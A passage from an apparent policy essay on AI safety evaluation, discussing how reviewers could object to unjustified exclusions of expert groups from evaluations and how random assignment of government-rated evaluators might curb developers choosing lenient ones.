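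An unjustified exclusion is not on that list. A reviewer who objected to leaving out biologists would have to show that the risk was significant, which is difficult when the complaint is that nobody has gathered the evidence. Lawmakers could add to the list the exclusion of a group for a reason that the evaluator has rejected and the developer has not defended. The agency could then act on the gap in the argument without waiting for proof of danger. But developers would also have more reason to choose lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests reducing this problem by having government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.
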